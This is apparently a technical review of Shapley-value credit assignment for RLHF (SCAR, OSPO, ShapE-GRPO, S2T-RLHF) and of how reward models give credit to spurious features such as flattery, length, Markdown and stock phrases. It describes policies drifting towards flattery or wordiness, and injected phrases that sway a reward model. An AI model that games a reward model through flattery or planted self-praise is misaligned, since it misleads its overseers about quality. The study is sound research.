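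Conditional methods can give credit to an input that the model ignores. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a model that outputs $y^2$ and never uses $x$. In its data, $y$ is usually 1 or 2, but in one very rare case both $x$ and $y$ are 5. The output for that case is 25, and the average output is about 2.5. Knowing either value is enough to identify the case, so $x$ and $y$ split the difference equally and get 11.25 each. In a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten inputs, the conditional method gave credit to all seven.

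SHAP, the most widely used system for applying Shapley values to a model's inputs, began with a conditional definition. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), its creators now favour replacing removed inputs without regard to the ones that remain, because the results have a causal interpretation. The most common software also uses this method.

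### Later words respond to earlier ones

The Shapley value averages over every order in which the players could be added, which suits players that have no natural order. For example, *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) divides a reward among several candidate answers, and the reward is the same whatever order they are listed in. The parts of a response do have an order, because the model wrote the explanation L to support an answer that was already there. Averaging over all orders therefore includes cases where L is added before the answer it explains.

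*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the symmetry condition, keeps the other three, and lets the analyst give some orders more weight than others. Counting only the orders with A before L gives the same shares as RED, so A's share measures what the answer adds before there is an explanation. If only the orders with L before A count, it measures what the answer adds once the explanation is in place.

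The choice can matter a great deal. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. With ordinary Shapley values, sex received a fairly small share of the credit. When they put age, sex, race and native country before inputs those four may influence, such as occupation and marital status, sex received the largest share. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to the analyst's assumptions a serious limitation.

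For text, one could restrict the orders further, to only the one in which the model wrote the tokens. If the missing text is also sampled from the policy, the coalition value of the first $t$ tokens is the value of that unfinished text. Each token's share is then the change in value it causes, which *OPPO* (2026) calls the ideal token-level advantage.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) keep all the orders but let a change affect what follows. They replace some of an agent's actions with ones drawn from a baseline policy. The agent repeats its other original actions while it is in the same state as before, and chooses again if the state has changed.

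In a game, an agent may return to its original path after taking a different action, but this can't happen in text because the state includes every earlier word. The earlier policy opens with F half the time, answers correctly half the time and always adds L. Its response with F and the right answer scores 5. If only the opener is replaced, half the time the policy writes F again and the right answer stays. Otherwise it writes a plain opener and then a new answer, for an average score of 2. Replacing the opener therefore lowers the average score by 1.5 points, to 3.5.

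Averaging over both orders gives F a credit of 1 and the right answer 1.5, whereas their advantages are 0.5 and 2. Replacing F lowers the score mainly because it also discards a right answer that the policy writes only half the time.

### The cost of scoring every coalition

A response with $n$ parts has $2^n$ coalitions. Scoring them all takes 8 runs of the reward model for three parts, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. A 300-token response would need about $10^{90}$ runs.

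One remedy is to average over a random sample of orders. In the tomato example, A adds 2 or 4 points equally often, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 1, and a sample of 100 orders gives a standard error of 0.1. But each order takes one run per part, so 100 orders for a 300-token response still take about 30,000 runs.

Another way is to score a sample of coalitions and fit a linear formula to the scores, with one coefficient per token. If the coalitions have the right weights, these coefficients estimate the Shapley values. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reward model and treats the coefficients as noisy estimates.

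The Shapley value can be calculated exactly for some simple models. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces a word in an answer back to a source text by taking a vote among the most similar passages. A token outside the nearest few can't change the result. A program can therefore count the coalitions in which a token matters without running each one, which it can't do for a reward model.

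The most effective way to reduce computation is to use fewer players. SCAR treats single tokens as players in very short responses, phrases in medium-length ones and sentences in long ones. A parser finds the phrases from the text's grammar.

Grouping also changes the shares. Suppose the answer A consists of three tokens and is worth nothing unless all three are present. If each token is a player, the 2 points that the answer and the explanation L earn together are split equally among four players instead of two. L's share falls from 1 to 0.5, and the answer's total rises from 3 to 3.5, only because we count the answer as three players instead of one.

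The *Owen value*, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, avoids this by averaging only over orders in which the members of each group come one after another. With the three answer tokens as a group, the answer and the explanation get 1 joint point each, and the answer tokens divide the answer's point. Each answer token then gets 1 point in total, and L and F get 1 each, which matches the original split.

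The Owen value also needs fewer coalitions than the Shapley value, because at most one group can be partly included at a time. Nine tokens in three groups of three require 80 coalitions instead of 512. Cao and colleagues use groups nested inside larger groups, so the number of runs grows with the square of the number of parts.

Nath and colleagues use "Owen value" for a different rule, which averages a part's contributions only over coalitions of neighbouring parts, up to a maximum width. For 20 parts and a maximum width of 5, there are only 90 such coalitions. If the empty coalition is included, the tomato response gets shares of 1, 2.67 and 1.33, because the rule skips the case where A joins F and L.

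Those shares happen to add up to 5, but this rule doesn't guarantee efficiency. If the first and third parts of a response earn a point only together and the middle part does nothing, the shares are 1/3, 0 and 1/3, which add up to 2/3 instead of 1. Nath and colleagues rescale the shares before using them, so the shortfall does no direct harm.

### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

Most objections to the Shapley value concern treating a share as the effect of changing something. The two differ even in the tomato example. A's share is 3 points, but deleting A from the full response lowers the score by 4. L's share is 1, but deleting L lowers the score by 2.

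A part of a response can also affect the score and still get a share of zero. Suppose a caveat scores 1 on its own, an answer scores 2 on its own, and the two together score 1. The caveat adds a point if it is added before the answer and removes a point if it is added after, so its share is 0. Yet deleting it from the full response would raise the score from 1 to 2.

Kumar and colleagues give a similar example with the formula $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$. At $x=1$ the output is 2, compared with an average of 0 when $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, so $x$ gets a share of 2. Any change to $x$ would lower the output, but someone might misread the positive share as a sign that a higher $x$ would be better.

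*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result. It covers any method, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the output minus a baseline average and which handles sums of single-input functions in the natural way. For any behaviour near the input of interest and any share, some model has both, because the share also depends on how the model behaves far from that input, and that behaviour can be adjusted to produce any share.

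A user therefore can't tell from the share alone whether raising an input would raise the output, and may do no better than guessing. The proof assumes continuous inputs and a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. In their experiments on tabular data and images, SHAP was close to random guessing. Simpler methods based only on small changes did better on some tabular datasets but not on images.

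A token has thousands of possible alternatives, so its share of the score is a poor guide to what would happen if the model wrote a different one. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a change by running the model again with it. If a part is only removed, the coalition scores already show the effect.

Some critics argue that Shapley values can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves this for functions of true-or-false inputs. It counts an input as relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output.

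The conditional Shapley value can give an irrelevant input a share of the score. Suppose a model outputs 1 if $x$ is 1 or $y$ is 0, and all four combinations of $x$ and $y$ are equally common. When both are 1, $x$ alone guarantees the output, so $y$ is irrelevant. But $y$ still gets −1/8, because if we don't know $x$, learning that $y$ is 1 lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2.

Whether that is a mistake depends on whether we want to know which inputs guarantee this output or how much each one contributes on average. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests the problem comes from counting coalitions that shouldn't be allowed. The same objection applies to text, where many coalitions are fragments no one would write.

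Repeating a statement can also reduce its total credit. Suppose the tomato response states the right answer twice, and either statement alone is enough to earn every point. L then comes after at least one of them in two thirds of the orders, so its share rises from 1 to 1.33. The two statements get 1.33 each, so the answer's total falls from 3 to 2.67 while the score stays at 5. Kumar and colleagues describe the same effect when a table of data contains two copies of one column.

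Of the several versions of the Shapley value, Sundararajan and Najmi recommend one that replaces each missing input with its value in a fixed baseline. They prove that it is the only method that meets a longer list of conditions. Someone still has to choose the baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi see as useful flexibility. For example, an explanation of a refused loan could use a baseline with the applicant's real age, so that it covers only things the applicant can change.

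The shares can also depend on chance in training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are closely correlated, no ranking can at once reflect a single model faithfully, stay the same after retraining, and put all the inputs in order. SHAP rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets when the same kind of model was retrained with a different random seed.

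Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP calculates the right values for each model. Averaging over at least 25 models made reversals rare, but it meant declaring ties between inputs that carry the same information. Their experiments did not include reward models, but two reward models trained on the same judgments could divide credit differently between traits that usually occur together in preferred responses. Exact Shapley values would reproduce that difference.

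## What happens when a model is trained on Shapley credit?

Training on Shapley credit usually produces higher reward-model scores than training on a single final reward. Automatic judges also prefer the resulting models, but by smaller margins. The best policy stays the same, as several papers claim, when policies are judged by a response's total reward. But PPO doesn't credit each token with that total, so its updates can favour a worse response.

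### SCAR step by step

SCAR is PPO with a different payment schedule. Once the policy has finished a response, the program divides the score among its tokens, phrases or sentences using Owen values, with blanks in place of missing parts. Each share goes to the last token of its part. A weight α then mixes the shares with the ordinary final score $R$:

$$r_t=\alpha\,\phi_t+(1-\alpha)\,R\cdot\mathbb{1}[t\text{ is the last token}].$$

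Here $\phi_t$ is the share of the part that ends at token $t$, and zero if no part ends there. The usual KL penalty is added at every token. In the constructed tomato response, the opener F, the answer A and the explanation L have shares of 1, 3 and 1, so the payments are:

| α | F | A | L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary PPO) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

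Shapley shares can be negative, unlike the attention weights in ABC. Cao and colleagues give the example of a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but ends by praising "a deeply powerful and moving story". Words in the complaint got negative rewards, while "powerful" got 2.2 and "moving" got 4.0. ABC gave most of its reward to tokens near the end, including the full stop.

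### SCAR's results

Cao and colleagues trained models on three tasks, using five random seeds for each task. They set α to 0.8 for film reviews and instructions, and to 1 for summaries. A sentiment classifier scored the film reviews, and reward models trained on human preferences scored the other two tasks. The table gives average scores on test prompts.

| Task and model | Final score only | Equal shares | SCAR |
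|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 small | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Following instructions, OpenLLaMA 7B | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR scored highest on all three. An equal split, which uses no information about which tokens mattered, achieved about a third of SCAR's gain on film reviews but did worse than the final score alone on instructions. Chan and colleagues had found the opposite, with equal shares hurting on film reviews and helping on dialogue. Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' code for both tasks, but measured the reward on test prompts after training instead of averaging it over training. The effect of spreading out a reward evidently depends on details that neither paper isolates.

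The summarization results are the best evidence that how credit is divided matters, because splitting it equally barely helped there, while SCAR gained 2.75 points. The reported spreads deserve some caution because several runs agree to two decimal places, which is rare for reinforcement learning runs with different seeds.

Automatic judges also preferred SCAR, but less decisively. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 1,000 summaries from each model and chose SCAR's over ordinary PPO's 61.2% of the time and over ABC's 60.3%. On instructions, GPT-4 Turbo chose SCAR's answers over PPO's 56.3% of the time and over ABC's 54.9%. Neither judge compared SCAR with equal shares.

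In the Bradley–Terry model, the 0.38-point lead on instructions corresponds to winning 59% of comparisons, close to the judge's 56.3%. The 2.75-point lead on summaries corresponds to winning 94%. The lead varies between summaries, which would lower that figure, but the judge's 61.2% is still far below it. Much of what the summary reward model scored highly apparently mattered little to the judge.

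Calculating the shares takes a lot of compute. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with tokens as players and 7 with phrases. The two versions reached similar rewards, though Cao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each in this comparison. Per GPU-hour, the token version earned less reward than ABC, while the phrase version earned more than any alternative.

### Is the best policy really unchanged?

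Cao and colleagues state as a theorem that a policy is best under SCAR's rewards exactly when it is best under the final score alone. They begin the proof with potential-based shaping but never produce a potential. They add up the rewards and show that each response's total is the same for any α. If two reward schemes give each response the same total, the expected total under any policy is also the same, so the same policies are best under both.

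That reasoning is correct, but it predicts what training will do only if each update uses the total reward. PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onward. If the text before the token already determines the earlier rewards, leaving them out is harmless because they act only as a baseline.

A Shapley share doesn't meet this condition because the program calculates it after the response is complete, and an early part's share can depend on what the policy wrote later. A later token can therefore raise an earlier part's reward without getting credit for it.

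A constructed example, not taken from the SCAR paper, shows the consequence. The first part of a response is fixed and scores 0 on its own. The policy chooses between two endings, b and c. Ending b scores 1 only when it follows the first part, while ending c scores 0.6 with or without it.

| Ending | First part alone | Ending alone | Both | Share of first part | Share of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
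| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The reward at the last step is $0.5\alpha+(1-\alpha)=1-0.5\alpha$ for b and 0.6 for c. When α exceeds 0.8, c has the higher reward at that step, so PPO moves the policy towards c, which scores 0.6, even though b scores 1. This happens because Shapley credit assigns half a point of b's score to the first part of the response, which the policy could not change. A perfect critic would not help, since it subtracts the same number from the rewards of both endings.

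The threshold can be much lower. Suppose that in the tomato example the policy has written only the answer A, worth 2. Adding the explanation L would bring the total to 4. Adding a friendly sign-off, which the reward model scores at 1.5 wherever it appears, would bring it to 3.5. L's share is only 1 because it splits with A the two points they earn jointly, while the sign-off keeps its whole 1.5. The sign-off therefore earns more than the explanation at the last step whenever α exceeds 0.5. At α = 0.8, the sign-off earns 1.9 and the explanation 1.6.

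This error disappears when the parts contribute independently, because an early part's share then doesn't depend on what follows. It matters most when later text gives earlier text its value, as when an explanation follows the answer it supports. SCAR's test scores measure complete responses, so any harm from the error on those three tasks was smaller than the benefit of earlier rewards. The KL penalty also limits how far a small bias can move the policy. These points suggest that the method will work well in practice, but they don't establish the theorem's stronger claim.

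RED avoids the problem because it assigns credit based only on the text so far, but it gives all the joint points to whichever part comes second. With ending b, the symmetry condition requires the first part to get half a point, but when the first part ends, nobody can know whether the policy will go on to earn it. So a rule that always satisfies symmetry can't always assign credit based only on the text so far.

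### When the parts are separate suggestions

The same difficulty arises even when the order of the parts doesn't affect the reward. *ShapE-GRPO* trains a model to offer several suggestions at once and scores the set by its best suggestion. If three suggestions are rated 5, 4 and 3, the set scores 5 and their Shapley shares are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. To calculate the advantage for a suggestion's tokens, the algorithm replaces the set's score with that suggestion's share multiplied by the number of suggestions.

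The paper's motivating example is a weekend trip near Seattle. Three national parks make a poor set of suggestions because the same people like all of them, and replacing one with a tour of the Boeing factory would serve more users. But Shapley credit can discourage that replacement. In a constructed version of the example, suppose the model has already suggested a park that 60% of users like. A second park would appeal to 50% of users, all of whom like the first park, and the factory tour would appeal to 20%, none of whom like the first park.

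The tour raises the share of users who find something they like from 60% to 80%, while the second park adds nobody. Yet when a user likes both parks, each park gets half the credit. The second park therefore gets an average credit of 0.25, against 0.2 for the tour, so the update favours the park. Ordinary GRPO would favour the tour on average, because it gives the second suggestion's tokens the score of the whole set.

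*ShapE-GRPO* proves that, for suggestions of equal length, the advantages in a response add up to the same total as in GRPO. As with SCAR, equal totals don't guarantee the same updates. The method beat GRPO in the paper's tests on summaries, code and film recommendations. Its main benefit there is that a useless suggestion no longer gets credit for a good one in the same response.

### Other units and other scores

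Three other methods divide a score among parts of a single response. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that replaces the Shapley value with bargaining between sentences.

| Method | Unit | How it measures a part | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR | Token, phrase or sentence | Reward model's score with missing parts blanked out | Total reward |
| Koo and colleagues | Token | Reward model's score with tokens masked | Total reward |
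| Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization (OSPO) | Phrase or sentence | Task score of neighbouring parts on their own | Average advantage per token |
| S2T-RLHF | Sentence, then token | Change in the reward model's score when single words are deleted | Total reward |

### Combining several attributions

Koo and colleagues estimate each token's share with SHAP and with LIME, a related method that gives more weight to masked responses close to the original. In both cases they then apply a softmax and multiply the resulting positive weights by the score.

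The softmax discards much of what the Shapley value provides. For the tomato response, it turns shares of 1, 3 and 1 into rewards of 0.53, 3.93 and 0.53. Even tokens that contribute nothing or do harm get a positive reward when the response's score is positive. If the score is negative, the most helpful part gets the largest penalty. For example, a response with a helpful part worth 1 and a harmful part worth −3 has a score of −2, and the softmax assigns −1.96 to the helpful part and −0.04 to the harmful one. Negative scores are not unusual, since a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

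Because the estimates are noisy, Koo and colleagues combine those from up to three sources (SHAP, LIME and the reward model's attention) with the ordinary final reward. They choose the weights by *Bayesian optimisation*, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to pick the next weights to try. In each of 25 trials, they train the policy on 80 responses and measure its reward on held-out prompts. They then use the best weights for a full training run.

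The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback. The win rates compare each model with its version before reinforcement learning, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo and adjusted for length.

| Source of token rewards | Helpfulness, reward | Helpfulness, wins (%) | UltraFeedback, reward | UltraFeedback, wins (%) |
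|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (final score only) | 5.94 | 48.7 | 4.35 | 57.6 |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4 | 4.42 | 61.4 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0 | 4.46 | 53.8 |
| SHAP, tuned weights | 5.99 | 55.8 | 4.37 | 60.8 |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned weights | 6.58 | 56.3 | 4.51 | 64.8 |
| All three, tuned weights | 5.74 | 51.0 | 4.44 | 59.6 |

SHAP alone did not reliably help, raising the win rate by 5 points on one dataset and lowering it by 4 on the other. The tuned combination of SHAP and LIME did best overall, but adding attention to it lowered every score in the table. Proper tuning would have prevented that drop, because it could have set attention's weight to zero. Koo and colleagues attribute the drop to too few trials for the number of weights. They also tested six tuned combinations, so luck probably accounts for some of the best one's lead.

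Their proof that the best policy is unchanged uses the sum of the shares of all the tokens so far, times a constant, as a potential. But a potential must have a single value for each text, and this sum doesn't, because they calculate each share from the complete response. In the tomato example, the text "F, A" has a value of 4 if L follows and 3 if the response stops there. The proof also leaves out the softmax.

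### Phrases in a search query

Nath and colleagues apply OSPO to online shopping. The policy expands a customer's query with details such as product type or material, and a search engine scores the result by how highly it ranks the right products. A part's share comes from adding it to neighbouring phrases, as described earlier. OSPO then uses the shares to redistribute GRPO's advantage $\hat A$ over the $T$ tokens of a response:

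$$A_t=T\cdot\frac{\phi_t}{\sum_{k}\phi_{k}}\cdot\hat A.$$

Multiplying by $T$ keeps the average advantage per token at $\hat A$, so longer responses don't get a weaker signal per token.

The formula works as intended when a response is better than its group's average, but not when it is worse. With shares of 1, 3 and 1, the multipliers are 0.6, 1.8 and 0.6. If the tomato response is the worst in a strong group, the formula penalizes the correct answer three times as much as the flattering opener. In a two-token response with shares of 3 and −1, the multipliers are also 3 and −1, so a below-average result makes the harmful token more likely.

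Nath and colleagues also tried ranking the tokens by share and using the ranks as weights. These weights can't reverse a token's direction, but they did worse than the formula above, so the reversals may be rare in practice. The table gives NDCG, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, for Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Amazon queries | H&M fashion queries |
|---|---|---|
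| DPO | 0.431 | 0.396 |
| GRPO | 0.418 | 0.379 |
| OSPO, ranks | 0.485 | 0.399 |
| OSPO, proportional shares | 0.522 | 0.436 |

The comparison with GRPO is fairly well controlled because both methods trained models on the same search scores. OSPO also scored higher than PPO with a trained critic on the fashion queries, with 0.422 against 0.403 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.361 against 0.333 for a smaller one.

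OSPO's lead over GRPO was smaller outside search. When the task was to summarise a customer's tastes and a reward model trained on preferences supplied the score, an automatic judge preferred OSPO's summaries 49.1% of the time and GRPO's 42.5%.

Allowing combinations with gaps, which the full Shapley value requires, cut NDCG on the Amazon queries to 0.113, from 0.782 with the best setting in that set of tests. Nath and colleagues attribute the drop to credit spreading across unrelated phrases. Another possible cause is that the formula divides by the sum of the shares, so the multipliers become enormous if positive and negative shares nearly cancel.

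OSPO makes the same claim about the best policy, but the lemma behind its redistribution formula establishes only that redistribution preserves the average advantage. A policy's choices depend on which tokens receive the credit, and the average does not determine that.

### Bargaining between sentences

Chen and colleagues argue that finer credit is not always better. A preference label is a noisy judgment of a whole response, and dividing it among hundreds of tokens can amplify the noise. S2T-RLHF therefore divides the score among sentences first.

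To measure a sentence's influence, the program deletes one word at a time, in up to three versions, and records how the score and the sentence's internal representation change. A regression summarises these changes as a vector $v_i$, which points in the direction of meaning that the reward model responds to. The program then looks for positive numbers $\beta_i$ that satisfy

$$u_i=\sum_j (v_i\cdot v_j)\,\beta_j=\frac{1}{\beta_i},$$

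a condition modelled on John Nash's solution to the problem of dividing a gain between bargainers. Each sentence gets a share of the score proportional to $u_i$. A small network, trained along with the policy, divides that share among the sentence's tokens.

If the vectors are at right angles to each other, $u_i$ is the length of $v_i$, so sentences with vectors of length 3 and 1 get 75% and 25% of the score. An insult that sharply lowers the score produces a long vector, just as an excellent answer does, and because length has no sign, both get a large share of the response's score. The bargaining measures how sensitive the reward model is to a sentence, whereas a Shapley share also shows whether the sentence helped.

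S2T-RLHF uses the shares only to scale PPO's advantage for each token, within fixed limits. Chen and colleagues prove that the shares add up to the original score, but they don't claim that the best policy stays the same.

The S2T-RLHF paper compares its method with SCAR by training Gemma-2-9B on Anthropic's preference data. With a larger reward model as the judge, S2T-RLHF won 45.8% of comparisons on that dataset and lost 44.1%. It also won more than it lost on three of four other datasets, but on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, it lost by 49.6% to 44.4%. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, it won by a wider margin in tests with two smaller policies, about 46% to 35% in each. A training step took 21.2 seconds with S2T-RLHF, compared with 27.0 for SCAR, 13.2 for ABC and 11.7 for ordinary PPO.

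Chen and colleagues also show a run in which SCAR failed. At an aggressive learning rate, about three times their usual one, the rewards of SCAR and ABC swung widely, fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while both policies kept moving away from the reference policy. S2T-RLHF remained stable. This is only one run. Chen and colleagues also describe SCAR as a token-level method, although Cao and colleagues recommend using sentences as the units for long responses, so the failure may reflect the size of the units more than the Shapley value itself.

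The paper's ablations suggest that the Shapley calculation matters less than the rest of the method. The full method won 53.3% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 38.3%. A version that gave every sentence an equal share of the credit won 51.4% and lost 38.8%.

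## Do spurious features absorb credit?

Spurious features do absorb credit. When flattery or length nearly always accompanies a real strength, the judgments determine only their combined credit, and training divides it in ways unrelated to the judge. Several remedies reduce the problem, but suppressing one spurious feature can push a policy towards another, and tests on a fixed set of responses can miss this.

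### How a fit divides the credit

Suppose a judge values a correct answer at 2 points and flattery at nothing. In the training data, every correct answer opens with flattery and no wrong answer does. A simple reward model scores each response by adding a weight $a$ if it is correct and a weight $b$ if it contains flattery. The judge picks the flattering correct answer over the plain wrong one 88% of the time, so fitting the judgments requires $a+b=2$. Both $a=2, b=0$ and $a=0, b=2$ reproduce the judgments perfectly.

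Developers often add a small penalty on the squares of the weights. Among weights that fit the data equally well, this favors setting both to 1, because that makes $a^2+b^2$ smallest. Gradient descent that starts from zero gives the same result even without the penalty, since both weights get the same update at every step.

The model now scores correctness alone at 1, flattery alone at 1 and the two together at 2, so the Shapley value gives each feature a share of 1. Those shares describe the model accurately, but the judge's own scores would give correctness 2 and flattery 0. The error starts to matter when a policy writes combinations that were not in the data. The model gives a flattering wrong answer the same score as a plain correct one, while the judge would pick the correct one 88% of the time.

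Flattery can also get more than half the credit. If the network's internal signal for flattery is twice as strong as its signal for correctness, the weights must satisfy $a+2b=2$, and the smallest weights that do are 0.4 for correctness and 0.8 for flattery. Flattery then contributes 1.6 of the 2 points. An easily detected feature can therefore take most of the credit due to a less detectable one.

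### What data would separate the two features

The most direct evidence comes from pairs that differ only in flattery. Suppose there are $n$ of the original pairs and $m$ pairs that show the same answer with and without the flattering opener, on which the judge is indifferent. With squared error for simplicity, and a penalty of weight κ, the fit minimises

$$n(a+b-2)^2+m\,b^2+\kappa(a^2+b^2)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{b}{a}=\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+m}.$$

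The number of original pairs drops out of the ratio, so adding more of them would not help. With κ = 10, flattery gets half as much weight as correctness after 10 separating pairs, and a tenth as much after 90. The judge's inconsistency also adds noise. In the Bradley–Terry model, 100 judgments with 50–50 odds give an estimate of flattery's worth with a standard error of 0.2 points.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that two other kinds of information can be enough. One is a measured stand-in for the spurious feature, such as a word count. The method keeps only the hidden factors that are statistically independent of the stand-in. This would fail badly in the constructed case, because correctness is statistically dependent on flattery in the data and the method would discard both.

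The other is a set of judges with different quirks. If every judge cares about all the real factors and no spurious factor sways every judge, the factors they share are the real ones. The proof also assumes that each judge's score is a weighted sum of the factors, and that the weights vary enough. But a spurious factor that sways every judge looks exactly like a real one. Length may be such a factor, since people in the survey by Chen, Zheng and Zhu perceived longer responses as more factual.

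DPO learns the same correlation without a reward model. Suppose the policy starts with even chances of flattering and of answering correctly, and whatever it learns about the answer applies after either opener. If $z_F$ and $z_A$ are the log odds of the flattering opener and of the correct answer, the gap between the implicit rewards is $\beta(z_F+z_A)$. A gap of 2 fits the data, and DPO raises both log odds equally. At β = 1, each ends at 1, so the policy flatters 73% of the time and answers correctly 73% of the time. With enough pairs that separate flattery from correctness, it would flatter 50% of the time and answer correctly 88% of the time.

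### Length, format and stock phrases

Length is the best-known example. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that reward models gave longer answers higher scores and that policies trained on them became wordier. Newer reward models vary widely in this bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) splits RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known better answer, by whether the better answer was longer. A model called FsfairX chose correctly 95.1% of the time when it was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. Another model, GRM, scored 89.9% and 89.3%. The two groups of pairs may differ in difficulty, but GRM's results suggest that difficulty alone doesn't explain FsfairX's 17-point gap.

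*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) measured the correlation between score and length among 64 answers to the same prompt. The correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.17 across five reward models. Pooling answers to different prompts gave correlations that averaged 0.32 in absolute value. The same-prompt correlations are more relevant to training because methods such as GRPO compare answers to the same prompt.

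Formatting has a stronger effect. RM-Bench, another collection of pairs, shows each right and wrong answer in several styles. The right answer has better formatting than the wrong one in Easy comparisons, equal formatting in Normal ones and worse formatting in Hard ones. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model from the Tulu 3 project chose correctly in 91.9% of Easy comparisons, 73.8% of Normal ones and 33.9% of Hard ones, where its score was below the 50% expected from guessing. Even a 70-billion-parameter model that Shinoda and colleagues tested got only 52.4% of the Hard comparisons right.

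In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much credit a meaningless phrase can absorb. They put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred responses in Anthropic's preference data and 20% of the rejected ones. If they did this independently for each response, the phrase appeared only on the preferred side in 64% of pairs and only on the rejected side in 4%, a ratio of 16 to 1. A Bradley–Terry reward model with no other information about the responses would then score a response 2.8 points higher for having the phrase.

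For testing, Yang and colleagues added the phrase to 30% of both preferred and rejected responses, so it didn't help predict which response was preferred. An ordinary reward model was 59.2% accurate, compared with 70.6% when they trained and tested a model without the phrase. If they again added the phrase to each response independently, only one response has it in 42% of test pairs. A model that always followed the phrase in those pairs, and was 70.6% accurate on the rest, would score about 62%, slightly better than the ordinary model. They call this a test of sycophancy, although the phrase doesn't agree with or praise anyone.

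*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tries a cruder manipulation.

The 2026 paper describes adding a warning that the answer may be misleading to the better answer, and a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe" to the worse one. In one example, this led a reward model to prefer July 4 over August 2, 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. But a person might also mark down an answer with such a warning, so the sentence added to the worse answer is a better test of whether the model rewards spurious features.

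These preferences carry over to policies. Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to choose the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained Gemma 2 on the pairs with DPO. The chosen response was longer in only 55% of pairs and had more bold text in 65%. Even so, the trained model's answers to a set of test questions grew from 1,323 to 1,538 characters on average, and bold markers per answer rose from 14.8 to 21.2.

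### Where reward models carry these signals

Shinoda and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity correlated with any of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They recorded activity at the last token, where the reward model computes its score. Most of the neurons with the strongest correlations were in early layers. Those correlated with length were mainly in the part of the attention mechanism that determines which earlier text the last token draws on.

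They then fixed the selected neurons, 1.7% of GRM's and 0.085% of FsfairX's, at their median values so that these neurons could no longer respond to differences between answers. FsfairX's accuracy when the better answer was shorter rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. Subtracting a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the better answer was longer. A neuron that correlates with length may contribute little to the score, and other neurons may carry the same information.

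Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one without, and looked for features that reliably responded to the formatting. The top 100 features were mostly in layers 1 to 3. But the researchers searched only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders reproduced later layers poorly. The neuron results are therefore better evidence that these signals are concentrated in early layers.

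The SteerRM method sets the ten strongest formatting features to zero whenever the reward model runs. Averaged over six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard comparisons and fell by 5.1 on Easy ones, where formatting had favored the right answer. Accuracy on Normal comparisons fell by 1 point, which is a better measure of unintended harm than the Easy drop. Features chosen on one model also worked on others, but sometimes with larger side effects. On the Tulu model, setting them to zero raised Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but cut Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%, so that model evidently used the same features to judge content.

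### Training on counterfactual pairs

Another approach is to create the missing comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Crome that does this without anyone having to list the spurious features in advance.

A language model lists the qualities that should determine the judgment, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time, changing as little else as possible. Each original and its rewrite form a preference pair with a known label. The reward model learns from these pairs how much each quality should count on its own.

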